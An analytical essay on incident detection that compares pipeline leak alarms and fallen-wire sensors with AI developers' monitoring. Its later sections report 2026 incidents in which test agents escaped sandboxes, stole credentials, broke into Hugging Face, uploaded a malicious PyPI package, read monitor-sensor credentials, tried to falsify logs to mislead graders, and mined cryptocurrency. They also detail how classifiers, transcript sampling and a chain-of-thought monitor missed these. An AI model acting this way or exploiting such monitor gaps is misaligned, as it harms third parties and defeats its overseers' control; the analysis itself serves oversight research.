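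People had noticed the smell, but they called 911 instead of the operator. At 9:25 the previous evening, a resident told the county's 911 centre about a very strong smell of natural gas or perhaps crude oil. Firefighters searched with gas detectors, found nothing and left. The detectors would probably not have registered the oil unless they were very close to it. Seven more calls came in over the next 14 hours. Dispatchers told callers that the fire department had already responded, and nobody contacted Enbridge.

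At 11:17 a worker from Consumers Energy, a local gas and electricity utility that had been getting calls about gas smells, rang Enbridge's emergency line to report oil running into a creek. Enbridge closed the valves on either side of the break a minute later, more than 17 hours after the pipe had split. The company had allowed eight minutes for recognising a leak and closing the valves when it calculated its worst-case spill.

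The manager's argument that no calls meant no rupture would have been sound if a rupture were almost certain to prompt a call to the control room. Suppose he had put the probability of a rupture at 50%. If 95% of ruptures led to a call by that time, the lack of calls would lower that probability to about 5%. If only 25% did, it would fall only to about 43%. The second case looks closer to the truth, because in a 2009 survey of people along pipelines, only 23% of the affected public and 47% of emergency officials said they were very well informed about pipelines in their community.

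The NTSB considered it natural that staff assumed column separation, because leak alarms were common and ruptures were rare. In 2010 the control room called in an analyst between 1.6 and 4.2 times per 12-hour shift on average, and one analyst said that three in five of these calls turned out to be column separation. Few of the controllers and shift leaders had ever experienced a rupture, and the simulator they trained on did not include CPM alarms. On Line 6B, however, staff had attributed only three alarms to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. They seem to have applied their experience of the whole network to a stretch of pipe where column separation was unusual.

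Similar delays have occurred before and since. In its earlier study of SCADA, NTSB identified the delay between recognising a leak and acting on it as the main problem in the accidents it reviewed. In October 2021, controllers of an underwater pipeline off Huntington Beach, California, received a series of leak alarms after an anchor strike damaged the pipe. The operator spent 14 hours troubleshooting before it shut the line down for the last time, according to an NTSB safety alert.

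### Giving a fallen wire a sensor

Line 6B had working sensors that registered the rupture within seconds. But a live wire on dry ground may draw too little current for an ordinary relay to detect, so for most of the history of electricity someone had to see the wire. Engineers have since found several other signs that can reveal a fallen wire.

A relay can detect a fallen live wire by its arcing. Where the wire touches the ground, the current often jumps irregularly through small gaps, which adds other frequencies to the US grid's regular 60 cycles a second. *Recent Utility Experience with High Impedance Fault Detection*, by Chai, Parsick and colleagues, describes a relay that measures the energy in those frequencies and checks whether it rises and falls at random. Dirty insulators and failing equipment also arc, so the relay reports a fallen wire only if the arcing follows a surge of current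 or a sudden loss of load. A falling wire often causes a surge by touching another wire, and a break causes a loss of load by cutting off the customers beyond it. The method fails on surfaces where the wire hardly arcs.

Utilities can also use customers' electricity meters to detect a broken wire. When a wire breaks, the homes beyond the break lose voltage, so the utility can query the meters and see which respond. The boundary between meters that respond and those that don't shows roughly where the wire is broken. EPRI reports that three utilities have working systems of this kind. The method works without arcing, but it can miss a wire that sags to the ground without breaking, because the wire may keep supplying the homes beyond it.

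The fastest method aims to cut the power before a broken wire lands. A wire falling freely from a 30-foot pole takes about 1.37 seconds to reach the ground (√(2*h*/*g*), where *h* is the height and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity). *Detection and Isolation of Broken Conductors in Power Distribution Systems* (Doshi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that acts within half a second, when the wire would have fallen only about four feet. Devices along the circuit measure voltage with precise time stamps and send the readings to a controller in the substation. When a wire breaks, the voltage rises slightly on the supply side, which has lost some of its load, and falls on the far side. When the controller detects these opposite changes, it sends a command to open the switches around the break.

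This system should work equally well over asphalt and wet grass because it detects the break rather than the wire's contact with the ground. It needs measuring devices on the branches the utility wants to protect and a very fast communications network. Like the meter method, it is designed for wires that break.

### Results from the field

The most recent results come from PacifiCorp, the utility in the western US whose engineers spent days tracing a loose connecting wire. Akers and colleagues recommend starting with settings that produce few false alarms and increasing the sensitivity as engineers learn what each circuit normally looks like. At first, PacifiCorp's detectors only raise alarms. The utility lets them cut power to a circuit once it has found and fixed the causes of any alarms there.

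This caution can delay cutting the power. During a snowstorm, a large tree fell across a line whose detector was still in the alarm-only stage. The detector registered a fallen wire eight minutes before the circuit's protection locked the power off. It had also registered other high-impedance faults 10 to 12 hours earlier. With tripping enabled, the detector could presumably have cut the power sooner.

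The falling-wire system has been in service since 2021. Doshi and colleagues, who include an engineer from San Diego Gas & Electric, report that it is used on seven circuits. Wires break so rarely that it will take a long time to learn from seven circuits how often the system misses a break.

PPL Electric, the Pennsylvania utility formerly called PP&L, has published clearer numbers for arc detection. *Practical Experience With High-Impedance Fault Detection in Distribution Systems—Continued* (Kistler, Heleniak and colleagues, 2022) reports 33 known high-impedance faults over three years, including fallen wires, failing equipment and other arcing. The detectors cut the power automatically in 10 cases, and staff cut it by hand after an alarm in 21. The other two faults went undetected because the circuits had carried too little current for the detectors to learn what was normal, which takes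 at least 24 hours. In eight more cases, a detector operated but nobody found a fault.

PPL therefore acted on 94% of the known faults, and 31 of its 39 operations (79%) were responses to real faults. The 94% is probably too high, because it leaves out any faults that were never discovered.

The manual cases also relied on evidence besides the detector's alarm. When an alarm arrives, PPL's staff look for another sign before acting, such as a sudden drop in load, lost voltage farther down the line, or a call from a customer or the emergency services. If they find one, they query the devices beyond the alarm, estimate where the wire is down and open the nearest switch. Similarly, automatic trips are possible only in the 15 minutes after ordinary protection has cut and restored the power, when a fallen wire is more likely. Public reports are thus one of the checks that make PPL's telemetry reliable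 enough to act on.

In one case, a tree was repeatedly touching a power line, and people nearby kept complaining about flickering lights long before staff identified the problem. Engineers looked back through the data only after the contact became severe enough for the system to report ordinary faults. They found that the detector had recorded arcing two years earlier.

The largest trial took place at Pepco, which serves Washington, DC, and its Maryland suburbs. Its relays cut the power without waiting for anyone to confirm the fault. Chai and colleagues followed about 780 relays for 17 months and recorded 42 trips for a suspected fallen wire. Crews found wires down in 29 cases, or about 70%. In six they found another fault, such as a burnt connection or a balloon caught in the line, and in seven they found nothing. Those seven unexplained blackouts amount to about five a year across the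 network, or one per 158 years of operation for a single relay.

This is a very good record compared with the pipeline example, in which 11 out of 12 alarms were false. Requiring arcing together with a surge or a loss of load probably explains much of it. But the 70% is the share of trips that were correct, not the share of fallen wires that Pepco's relays caught. The study started from the trips, so it would not include fallen wires that didn't cause one.

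Pepco's logs also record a circuit that tripped at 10:09, three minutes before a customer reported a wire down. The relay had already made the line safe, but it had blacked out the whole feeder without showing where the wire lay, which the customer could tell the utility.

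## Who finds pipeline leaks first

US pipeline operators must report serious leaks to the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA). Since January 2010, the forms have included a question about how the operator first learned of the leak. The answers can be used to compare how often alarms, staff and passers-by were first to detect a leak, across hundreds of leaks.

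Shaw and colleagues made this comparison for PHMSA using 1,337 incidents from 1 January 2010 to 7 July 2012. For oil and other hazardous liquids, and for gas transmission, they included only leaks along the right-of-way, the strip of land a pipeline runs through, which left 197 liquid and 141 gas transmission releases. Staff can easily check equipment at an operator's own sites, so leaks there are a poor test of remote detection. For gas distribution, the local networks that serve homes, they used all 276 incidents. They did not check the operators' answers about who first identified each leak.

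| First identifier | Hazardous liquids | Gas transmission | Gas distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room (controller or automatic system) | 33 (17%) | 22 (16%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Operator's staff, contractors and patrols | 52 (26%) | 52 (37%) | 54 (20%) |
| Public | 45 (23%) | 38 (27%) | 19 (7%) |
| Emergency responders | 14 (7%) | 4 (3%) | 157 (57%) |
| Whoever caused the release | 11 (6%) | 15 (11%) | 32 (12%) |
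| Other | 10 (5%) | 10 (7%) | 13 (5%) |
| No answer | 32 (16%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 197 | 141 | 276 |

The public and emergency responders together were the first to find 30% of liquid and gas transmission releases, nearly twice as many as the control room. Operators' own field staff also found more than the control room, but air and ground patrols found only 14 of the liquid releases and 12 of the gas transmission ones. The reporting form has no category for third-party monitoring.

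According to IRE's *Leak detection systems not providing as much protection as the public has*, Lisa Song of InsideClimate News found a similar pattern in a decade of federal data, with the public detecting far more oil spills than leak detection technology had.

Shaw and colleagues also report how often automatic systems helped detect leaks from liquid pipelines when those systems were working. CPM, the leak detection software, assisted in 17 of 86 releases (20%). SCADA, which supplies its readings, assisted in 43 of 152 (28%), so a working SCADA system did not help detect about 72% of releases. The form asks separately whether a system assisted and who first identified the leak, so these counts can include leaks that someone else identified first. The two systems together were the first identifier in only 23 releases. In at least ten of the 43 SCADA cases, the operator named someone outside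 the control room as the first identifier, or gave no answer.

### Large leaks and small ones

Meter error hides small leaks from automatic systems, so they should be better at detecting large ones. In joint comments on a draft of the study, two oil industry associations pointed out that automatic systems were first to identify 12% of all the liquid releases but 39% of the larger ones (API/AOPL, 2012).

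The larger releases were 28 from the pipe itself that each spilled more than the average of 29,230 gallons. Automatic systems were the first to detect 11 of these, and controllers were the first to detect another two. Automatic systems were first for only 12 (7%) of the other 169 releases, nearly all of which were smaller. The pattern was the same in gas transmission, where SCADA was the first to detect 10 of the 22 largest releases from the pipe (45%) and 11 of the other 119 (9%).

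The most important channel therefore depends on whether one counts leaks or gallons. The 28 large releases made up 14% of the liquid leaks but 69% of the liquid spilled. An operator that wants to limit the total volume spilled has good reason to rely on its control room, but it will hear about most of its smaller leaks from people.

The size of a spill also depends on how soon someone finds it. A burst pipe that software detects within minutes may spill less than the average, while a small leak that nobody notices for weeks may spill more. Sorting leaks by how fast the liquid escaped, rather than by total volume, would test the instruments better.

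Two cases from 2010 show that detection can vary widely even among large releases. On 8 January, an Enbridge oil pipeline broke near Neche, North Dakota, at about 11:37 p.m. A low-pressure alarm started an emergency shutdown a minute later, and the section was fully isolated by 11:49. About 159,000 gallons escaped. Without the alarm, the oil might have gone unnoticed for a long time at that hour in midwinter. In August, a propane pipeline at Gilboa, New York, leaked about 138,000 gallons. SCADA and CPM were both working, but neither helped detect the leak. Local residents noticed it and phoned the operator.

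An alarm can also come before the first 911 call and still be too late. The incident data count one such case, in Thomson, Georgia, in July 2010, as a success for automatic detection. A landowner punctured a propane pipeline with his bulldozer. The drop in pressure set off control room alarms at about 10:40 a.m., five minutes before he called 911, and the controllers began stopping pumps at about 10:46. His son was on the phone to 911 when the propane exploded and killed him.

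Accufacts (2012), a pipeline consultancy that supported the study, concluded that remote detection was well under 20% reliable. The 12% figure supports this only if "reliable" means detecting the leak first. An alarm may work properly and still come after a call from the person whose digger hit the pipe. Accufacts also wrote that automatic systems had detected much less than 20% of large releases, which does not fit the 11 out of 28 (39%).

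### Objections from the industry

PHMSA's *Summary of Comments to Leak Detection Draft Report and Contractor Responses* records a dispute over whether the public counts as a source of leak detection. INGAA, which represents interstate gas pipeline companies, complained that the study concentrated on SCADA and CPM although people had found almost 80% of the gas transmission leaks. The contractors replied that the public and emergency responders find leaks more by chance, and said they did not consider either group a detection source.

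INGAA seems right to count leaks found by chance, since they were still detected. Its members also had a stake in the result, because the study could have led to rules requiring them to buy more equipment. But the contractors' point matters when an operator chooses its main way of detecting leaks, because the operator cannot arrange for a passerby to be nearby when a leak occurs.

APGA, an association of publicly owned gas utilities, objected to the figure of under 1% for gas distribution. It estimated that over 90% of distribution operators have no control room or SCADA system. If so, the figure mostly reflects missing equipment. Still, SCADA was in place for 60 of the 276 incidents, and it helped detect only 13 of them and was the first means of detection in one. This may be because local networks, as APGA describes them, typically have pressure sensors and flow meters only where gas enters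 and leaves, so a leak under a side street may barely affect any reading.

One of API/AOPL's complaints was that the form doesn't ask who found the smallest liquid releases, which makes it look as if operators failed to answer. Leaving out the 32 reports without an answer raises the control room's share only from 17% to 20%.

Another criticism was that Shaw and colleagues had interviewed only nine of about 350 liquid pipeline operators. The small sample weakens their account of industry practice but doesn't affect their incident count. All nine operators reportedly said they never installed extra meters purely to find leaks, but API/AOPL replied that several operators do, including some of the nine.

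API/AOPL also disputed that flow meters are rarely accurate to better than about 1%. It said that even a bad meter is accurate to 0.5%, and that the meters used when oil changes hands can achieve 0.25%. On a pipeline carrying 10,000 barrels an hour, an error of 0.25% would hide a leak of up to 25 barrels an hour, compared with 100 for an error of 1%. But even the smaller leak would spill 600 barrels in a day. Better meters also don't remove the uncertainty about how much oil the pipe is holding.

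### The leaks that operators need not report

During the study period, a gas operator had to report a release if it killed or hospitalized someone, caused at least $50,000 in damage, or lost at least three million cubic feet of gas. It also had to report any other event it judged significant. A liquids operator could have to report a spill of as little as five gallons.

Few distribution incidents met the reporting threshold for gas volume. Only 29 of the 276 released more than about one million cubic feet, so roughly nine in ten must have qualified because of injury, damage or the operator's judgement. The gas caught fire in 186 incidents and exploded in 71. If a resident smells the odorant and phones the gas company, and a crew repairs the leak that afternoon, the company normally has nothing to report.

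Suppose a city has 1,000 gas leaks. Residents report 950 of them early enough for a repair, and none of those becomes a federally reportable incident. Nobody notices the other 50 until 20 of them cause serious fires, which the fire department reports to the gas company. The federal records would then contain 20 incidents, all listing emergency responders as the first to identify the leak. Residents would appear to have found nothing, although they found 95% of the leaks. If a publicity campaign raised that share to 98%, the number of fires might fall to eight, but residents' share of the recorded incidents would still be zero.

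This probably explains much of why emergency responders are recorded as the first to report 57% of distribution incidents and the public only 7%. The responders' share may also include many public reports, since firefighters usually go to a house because someone has called them. The form records how the operator learned of the incident, so it can omit the original caller.

Very many leaks fall below the threshold. The regulator in Washington, DC, counted 1,499 gas leaks in 2025, more than five times the number of distribution incidents nationwide over the 30 months of the study. The Railroad Commission of Texas' *PS-95 Leaks by Cause* lists 38,395 leaks, including 5,266 from stripped threads. PHMSA also publishes the number of leaks distribution operators have repaired, according to its *Data & Statistics*. A fair estimate of the share found by the public would also require knowing who found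 the leaks below the threshold.

The bias is weaker for liquids because the threshold is much lower, so the liquids column of the table is the best guide to how the channels compare. It still leaves out leaks nobody found, as the other columns do.

### What the form counts as finding a leak

The report on the Marshall spill shows another problem with these records. Enbridge wrote that it identified the incident at 11:41 a.m. on 26 July 2010, and it listed the public as the first identifier. It also wrote that neither SCADA nor CPM had helped detect the leak. But the evening before, the control room had received alarms and 911 had received a first call about the smell. The "public" was presumably the utility worker who called Enbridge.

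The first identifier on the form can therefore be whoever first convinced the operator, rather than whoever or whatever first noticed a sign of the leak. The control room's 17% is the share of leaks that its staff recognised before anyone else reported them, and the instruments may have registered many more. API/AOPL made a related argument that the controller is the real leak detector, because someone has to interpret the alarm.

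The reports are also a poor guide to detection delay. Operators record when they identified the release, which may be long after it began. For Marshall, the study lists zero minutes from detection to shutdown, although the pipe had split nearly 18 hours before the recorded time of detection. In 47 of the 197 liquid reports, the times of identification and shutdown were identical. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, judged PHMSA's data on response times unreliable. Some of the time fields were optional, and operators told GAO they interpreted them in different ways.

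### Comparing one operator with another

Operators must file their reports within 30 days of an incident, and PHMSA makes the data public in PHMSA's *Gas Distribution, Gas Transmission & Gathering, LNG incidents and Hazardous Liquid Accident* dataset. *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways*, by Alek Hutson, uses a much longer series than Shaw and colleagues had. It covers 1,976 gas transmission and gathering incidents from 2010 to 2024. (Gathering lines carry gas from the wells.)

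Hutson points out that the data include only incidents that someone detected and that crossed the reporting threshold. An operator that installs better sensors may therefore report more incidents without having more leaks. How operators discover incidents also varies with the cause of the failure and the type of system, and is linked to how quickly they shut the line down. As a result, a comparison between two operators can reverse once the analyst accounts for the mix of ways their incidents were discovered.

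A made-up example shows how this can happen. Two operators each have 100 incidents, and the table gives the number in which each shut the line down within an hour.

| Who found the leak | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | 60 of 80 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Anyone else | 4 of 20 (20%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All incidents | 64 of 100 (64%) | 46 of 100 (46%) |

Operator B responds faster than Operator A however a leak is discovered. Operator A has the shorter overall response time because its control room finds most of its leaks, and both companies respond faster to leaks found that way.

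Which comparison is fairer depends on why the detection routes differ. If A has more large ruptures, which instruments detect easily, adjusting for detection route is fairer to B. But if A's control room finds more leaks because the company paid for better sensors, the adjustment would remove the benefit of that investment from the comparison.

Not every pattern in the data comes from the detection route. Hutson finds that incidents caused by corrosion are severe however operators discover them.

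### Estimating how many leaks nobody found

If two detection channels cover the same pipelines independently, the overlap between the leaks they detect gives an estimate of how many leaks both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose that channel A finds 60 leaks, channel B finds 40, and 12 of these are the same leaks. A therefore found 12 of B's 40 leaks, or 30%. If B's leaks are a fair sample of all leaks, A found about 30% of the total as well. Its 60 leaks are then 30% of about 200. In general:

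total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

The estimated total here is 60 × 40 / 12 = 200 leaks. Together the channels found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different leaks, so they missed about 112. Counting only the known leaks would put A's share at 68% (60 out of 88), more than twice the estimated true share of 30% (60 out of 200).

The estimate is too low if both channels tend to find the same leaks. Suppose there are 190 leaks, 40 large and 150 small. A finds 30 of each kind and B finds 20 of each. Within each group the channels are independent, so both find the same 15 large leaks and four small ones. The formula then gives 60 × 40 / 19, or about 126 leaks, which is 64 too few. Both channels are better at finding large leaks than small ones, which increases their overlap and makes them look more thorough than they are.

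Estimating each group separately solves the problem in this example. The estimates are 30 × 20 / 15 = 40 large leaks and 30 × 20 / 4 = 150 small ones, which add up to the correct total of 190. In practice, analysts would probably not know every characteristic that makes a leak easy to find. Leaks that neither channel can detect, such as a slow seep with no smell, would still be missing from the estimate.

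The formula instead overestimates the number of leaks if the channels tend to find different ones. Alarms may detect large leaks in remote areas while residents smell small ones in town. If there were 200 leaks but the two channels had only six in common instead of 12, the formula would give 400.

Prompt repairs can also make the estimate too high. Once a crew has fixed a leak that a resident reported, the software can no longer detect it, so the overlap shrinks.

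The question about who first identified a leak records only one finder, so it cannot show how many leaks both the public and the sensors detected. The questions about whether SCADA or CPM assisted are more useful for this, but the answers depend on the operator's judgement after the event. A better method would be to search the stored sensor data after every public report, and to ask nearby residents after every alarm whether they had noticed anything.

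## What AI developers' own monitoring catches and misses

A pipeline controller has to infer a leak from a few pressure and flow readings. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can record far more, including every request the model receives, every answer it gives and every command it runs as an agent. The developer can often also store the model's chain of thought, the text the model writes while working out what to do. Somebody or something still has to read these records, and there are far too many for people to read.

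There is less evidence about who notices incidents first for AI than for pipelines, because AI has no long series of standard incident forms like PHMSA's. The AI evidence comes mainly from one study of Microsoft's cloud services and from the accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face published of the 2026 break-ins.

### Three layers of monitoring

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers layer their automatic monitoring. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as allowed and prohibited, check what users send and what the model answers during the conversation, so they have to be fast. Slower classifiers, which use more computing power, then recheck the traffic that the fast ones flagged. Other monitors periodically review logs and can find failures that the real-time classifiers miss.

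Only the real-time layer can stop an action before it happens. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published after its own incidents, describes a real-time classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human if an agent under test tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access.

The slower check reduces the number of false alarms that reach staff, much as a second check does for a pipeline's leak alarms. But it cannot catch dangerous conversations that the fast classifiers missed, because it never receives them. Only a log review that includes unflagged traffic can find those conversations.

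False alarms in the real-time layer hindered Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in. Staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the filters could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from an attacker.

Outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly each developer monitors its models. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs. The other five, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, were ambiguous or made only a broad commitment. They caution that these documents don't show everything a company does internally. OpenAI, for example, had been monitoring its internal coding agents for some time.

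### What no layer records

Some developers publish the weights of their models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the break-in, it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, so none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company and GLM-5.2's developer received no telemetry. A criminal could run the same model just as privately. At first Hugging Face did not know whether its intruder was using an open-weight model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. If it had been an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines, no AI developer would have had logs to search.

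Developers also cannot review records they have deleted, although a real-time classifier can check a conversation before the company deletes it. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January 2026. If it had deleted its test transcripts after 90 days, the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it. There are good reasons to delete customers' conversations early, however. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, and that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from anonymised records.

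Other harm happens after the conversation has ended. If a model gives plausible but wrong advice about a medicine and the user follows it a week later, the developer's log contains only an ordinary exchange. According to Sidhu and colleagues, developers may be unable to detect some incidents, especially those with diffuse effects, and finding them then depends on reports from the people affected. Even when signs of harm are recorded, they may be scattered among the developer, a cloud provider and the company whose app uses the model.

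### Incidents that people report first

People are also the first to notice many problems in systems that the operator monitors closely. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3% of them, and automatic monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

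These people included Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so the share that customers found must be lower than 38.3%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the services being new. Nearly half of them (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different ones for every 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74 in other services.

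The monitors may also have been measuring the wrong thing. One example monitor in the study raises an alert when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. This works for an outage, but a model that answers fluently and wrongly returns no error, so the failure rate stays normal. Such cases made up 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, and users often identified and reported them. These cases include gibberish, poor answers and content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

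Human reports about the AI services were also more reliable than the monitors' alerts. About 11.0% of the incidents reported by monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those reported by people. In the other services, monitors had a slightly lower false-alarm rate than people, 3.8% against 4.8%. But engineers resolved the AI incidents faster when a monitor had reported them, because the monitor's ticket usually named the failing service and often linked to a troubleshooting guide, whereas a customer could only describe what had gone wrong.

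The 11% is far lower than the figure in the pipeline example, largely because faults in a busy cloud service are common. A model breaking into another company's systems is much rarer, so a larger share of the alarms for such break-ins would be false.

Sidhu and colleagues cite the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automatic detection. The figure shows that faulty output is hard to monitor. But the study covers the reliability of one company's services, and its data end in early 2024, so it cannot show how often people would be the first to notice an agent doing something dangerous. The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence on that question.

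### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion that includes the times of its alerts. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

| Date (2026) | Who noticed | What they noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent exchanging messages with other agents, and forbidden internet access | The agents' messages continued in June |
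| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool, then its responders | A scan of the internal network, which they traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's monitoring systems, then its responders | A server failure, and signs that someone had taken control of the server | OpenAI took the server offline; tests resumed on 7 July |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | An intrusion into its production systems | It removed the intruder and disclosed the intrusion |
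| 17 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face's disclosure | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unusual activity on internal accounts | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. It was correct, and investigators promptly found the right cause. They also noticed that the agents were using an internal server as a message board. But the on-call staff saw no need to stop the network scanning, perhaps because it is expected of a model in a hacking test.

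The responders' findings also seem not to have spread widely. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the message board or appreciate why it mattered on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI replaced a damaged server, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests. An agent reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

The second alert also depended on luck. The agents used the server so heavily that it failed, and responders found signs of a takeover while restoring it. Agents that put less load on the server might have gone unnoticed for longer.

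Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion itself. OpenAI's records show that a Hugging Face server first leaked confidential data early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the break-in "earlier this week", so if its week starts on a Monday, detection took two to five days. It has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had caused some delay.

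Nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI, the operator, learned that its agents were probably responsible. By then it had known about the break-in for at least three days. Hugging Face could not name the operator in its disclosure, and OpenAI read the disclosure as a customer whose data might have been exposed. Similarly, 911 callers in Marshall reported a real sign of the spill, but nobody connected it with the company that could stop it.

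The alert of 19 July was triggered by agents taking over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, activity that OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the agents itself. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, OpenAI would probably have learned of the break-in later, perhaps from Hugging Face.

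Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read hundreds of stored credentials, including some for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. Unlike a leaking pipe, an agent might obtain the credentials for the sensors that monitor it, and the operator then has to consider whether their readings are still genuine. OpenAI also found that models in training had sometimes tried to alter or erase their message logs to mislead the programs grading them. The attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

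OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of chains of thought, which had focused on internal coding rather than research. It says that if the present system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour with hindsight. A day's warning is also much less than the two weeks OpenAI actually had. The new monitors would have helped mainly by showing responders what the agents were trying to do, which they could only infer from a network scan.

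### Anthropic's unread transcripts

Anthropic received no alerts about its models' break-ins. It learned of them only by searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure. The first search, which covered 141,006 test runs, found three of the four incidents.

In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says it wanted to disclose quickly and used an AI agent to look for the relevant transcripts. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the fourth incident, from January, among them. The Next Web gave a different order of events, linking the discovery to a search of 481 million transcripts.

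Anthropic only then searched the 481 million transcripts, which covered many kinds of training and testing. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which were too many for people to read, and found the same four incidents again but nothing else of similar severity. The four incidents took place in seven test runs, so roughly one in a million of the flagged transcripts came from one of them.

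The victims gave little warning of the break-ins. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them. Anthropic's post that day said the affected organisations had not noticed, although the company was still trying to reach the third. It has since notified everyone affected. Hugging Face, which has its own AI-assisted monitoring, may therefore be better than most victims at detecting break-ins. An operator that relies on complaints from typical companies could take a long time to learn of one.

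An outsider did notice a problem in one of the incidents, in which Claude uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package within about an hour, after 15 outside systems had installed it. But they could not detect that an AI model under test had uploaded it, and PyPI learned of Claude's role from Anthropic only after the log review. Claude kept working and was preparing another package when its session ran out of time.

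The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so real-time monitoring would have left plenty of time to intervene. But Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only afterwards. Sampling works well for finding common problems but often misses rare ones. By the witness formula, if a developer reviews 5% of its transcripts at random, an incident confined to one run has a 5% chance of being in the sample, and one spread over four runs has a 19% chance. Three of Anthropic's four incidents were single runs, and even if one was sampled, the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem.

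Anthropic later tested whether its current monitors would have caught the first three incidents. It reports that its new real-time blocking monitors reliably detect this kind of behaviour, and that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents. Another set of classifiers, which checks what agents do in products such as its coding tool, would have blocked two. The results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the test provides little evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour or how many false alarms they would raise in daily use.

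Most worryingly, a new log-review monitor that reads the chain of thought of the model, Claude Mythos 5, missed the PyPI incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that the internet it could reach was a simulation, and the monitor therefore concluded that no real harm was occurring. When Anthropic showed other copies of the same model the individual results of the model's commands without the surrounding reasoning, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of cases.

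A faulty flow meter's errors usually don't depend on whether there is a leak, but a model's chain of thought can be most misleading when the model is doing something harmful, because it may contain a justification for the harm. A second monitor that saw only the actions and their results might have caught this case. Pipeline operators want two leak detectors that don't share a meter for much the same reason. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's pre-deployment tests.

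Anthropic also found near misses when it ran automatic monitors over recent internal tests. Models had made use of several badly configured sandboxes, though none of this had led to a break-in elsewhere. Log review is well suited to finding such cases because a near miss leaves no victim to report it.

### Alarms on the operator's own machines

Ordinary security alarms have caught some agents in time. AISI describes a test task that it had accidentally made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert, and no damage resulted.

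Researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that presents ROME, describes a training system whose ROCK component runs agents in secure, sandboxed environments. During training, the agent nevertheless mined cryptocurrency and opened hidden network connections, which set off security alarms, according to the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling*. The OECD's entry is a weak source for finer detail because an AI system wrote the summary and the attached explanation discusses unrelated events.

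An alarm about hidden connections or cryptocurrency mining can look much the same whether the cause is an outside hacker, a badly configured server or the model itself. Security staff have dealt with hackers and bad configurations for decades, so they are likely to suspect those first. To identify an agent as the cause, someone has to compare the time of each alarm with the agent's activity log. Different teams may watch the network and train the model, as the confusion at OpenAI in July suggests.

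In these cases, as in OpenAI's alert of 19 July, the agent had interfered with systems belonging to the organisation running it. The operator had alarms on those systems, whereas OpenAI had none on Hugging Face's servers. An operator's telemetry is therefore likely to detect agents that attack the operator better than agents that attack someone else, unless it also covers what the agents write and do.

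### From a record to a decision

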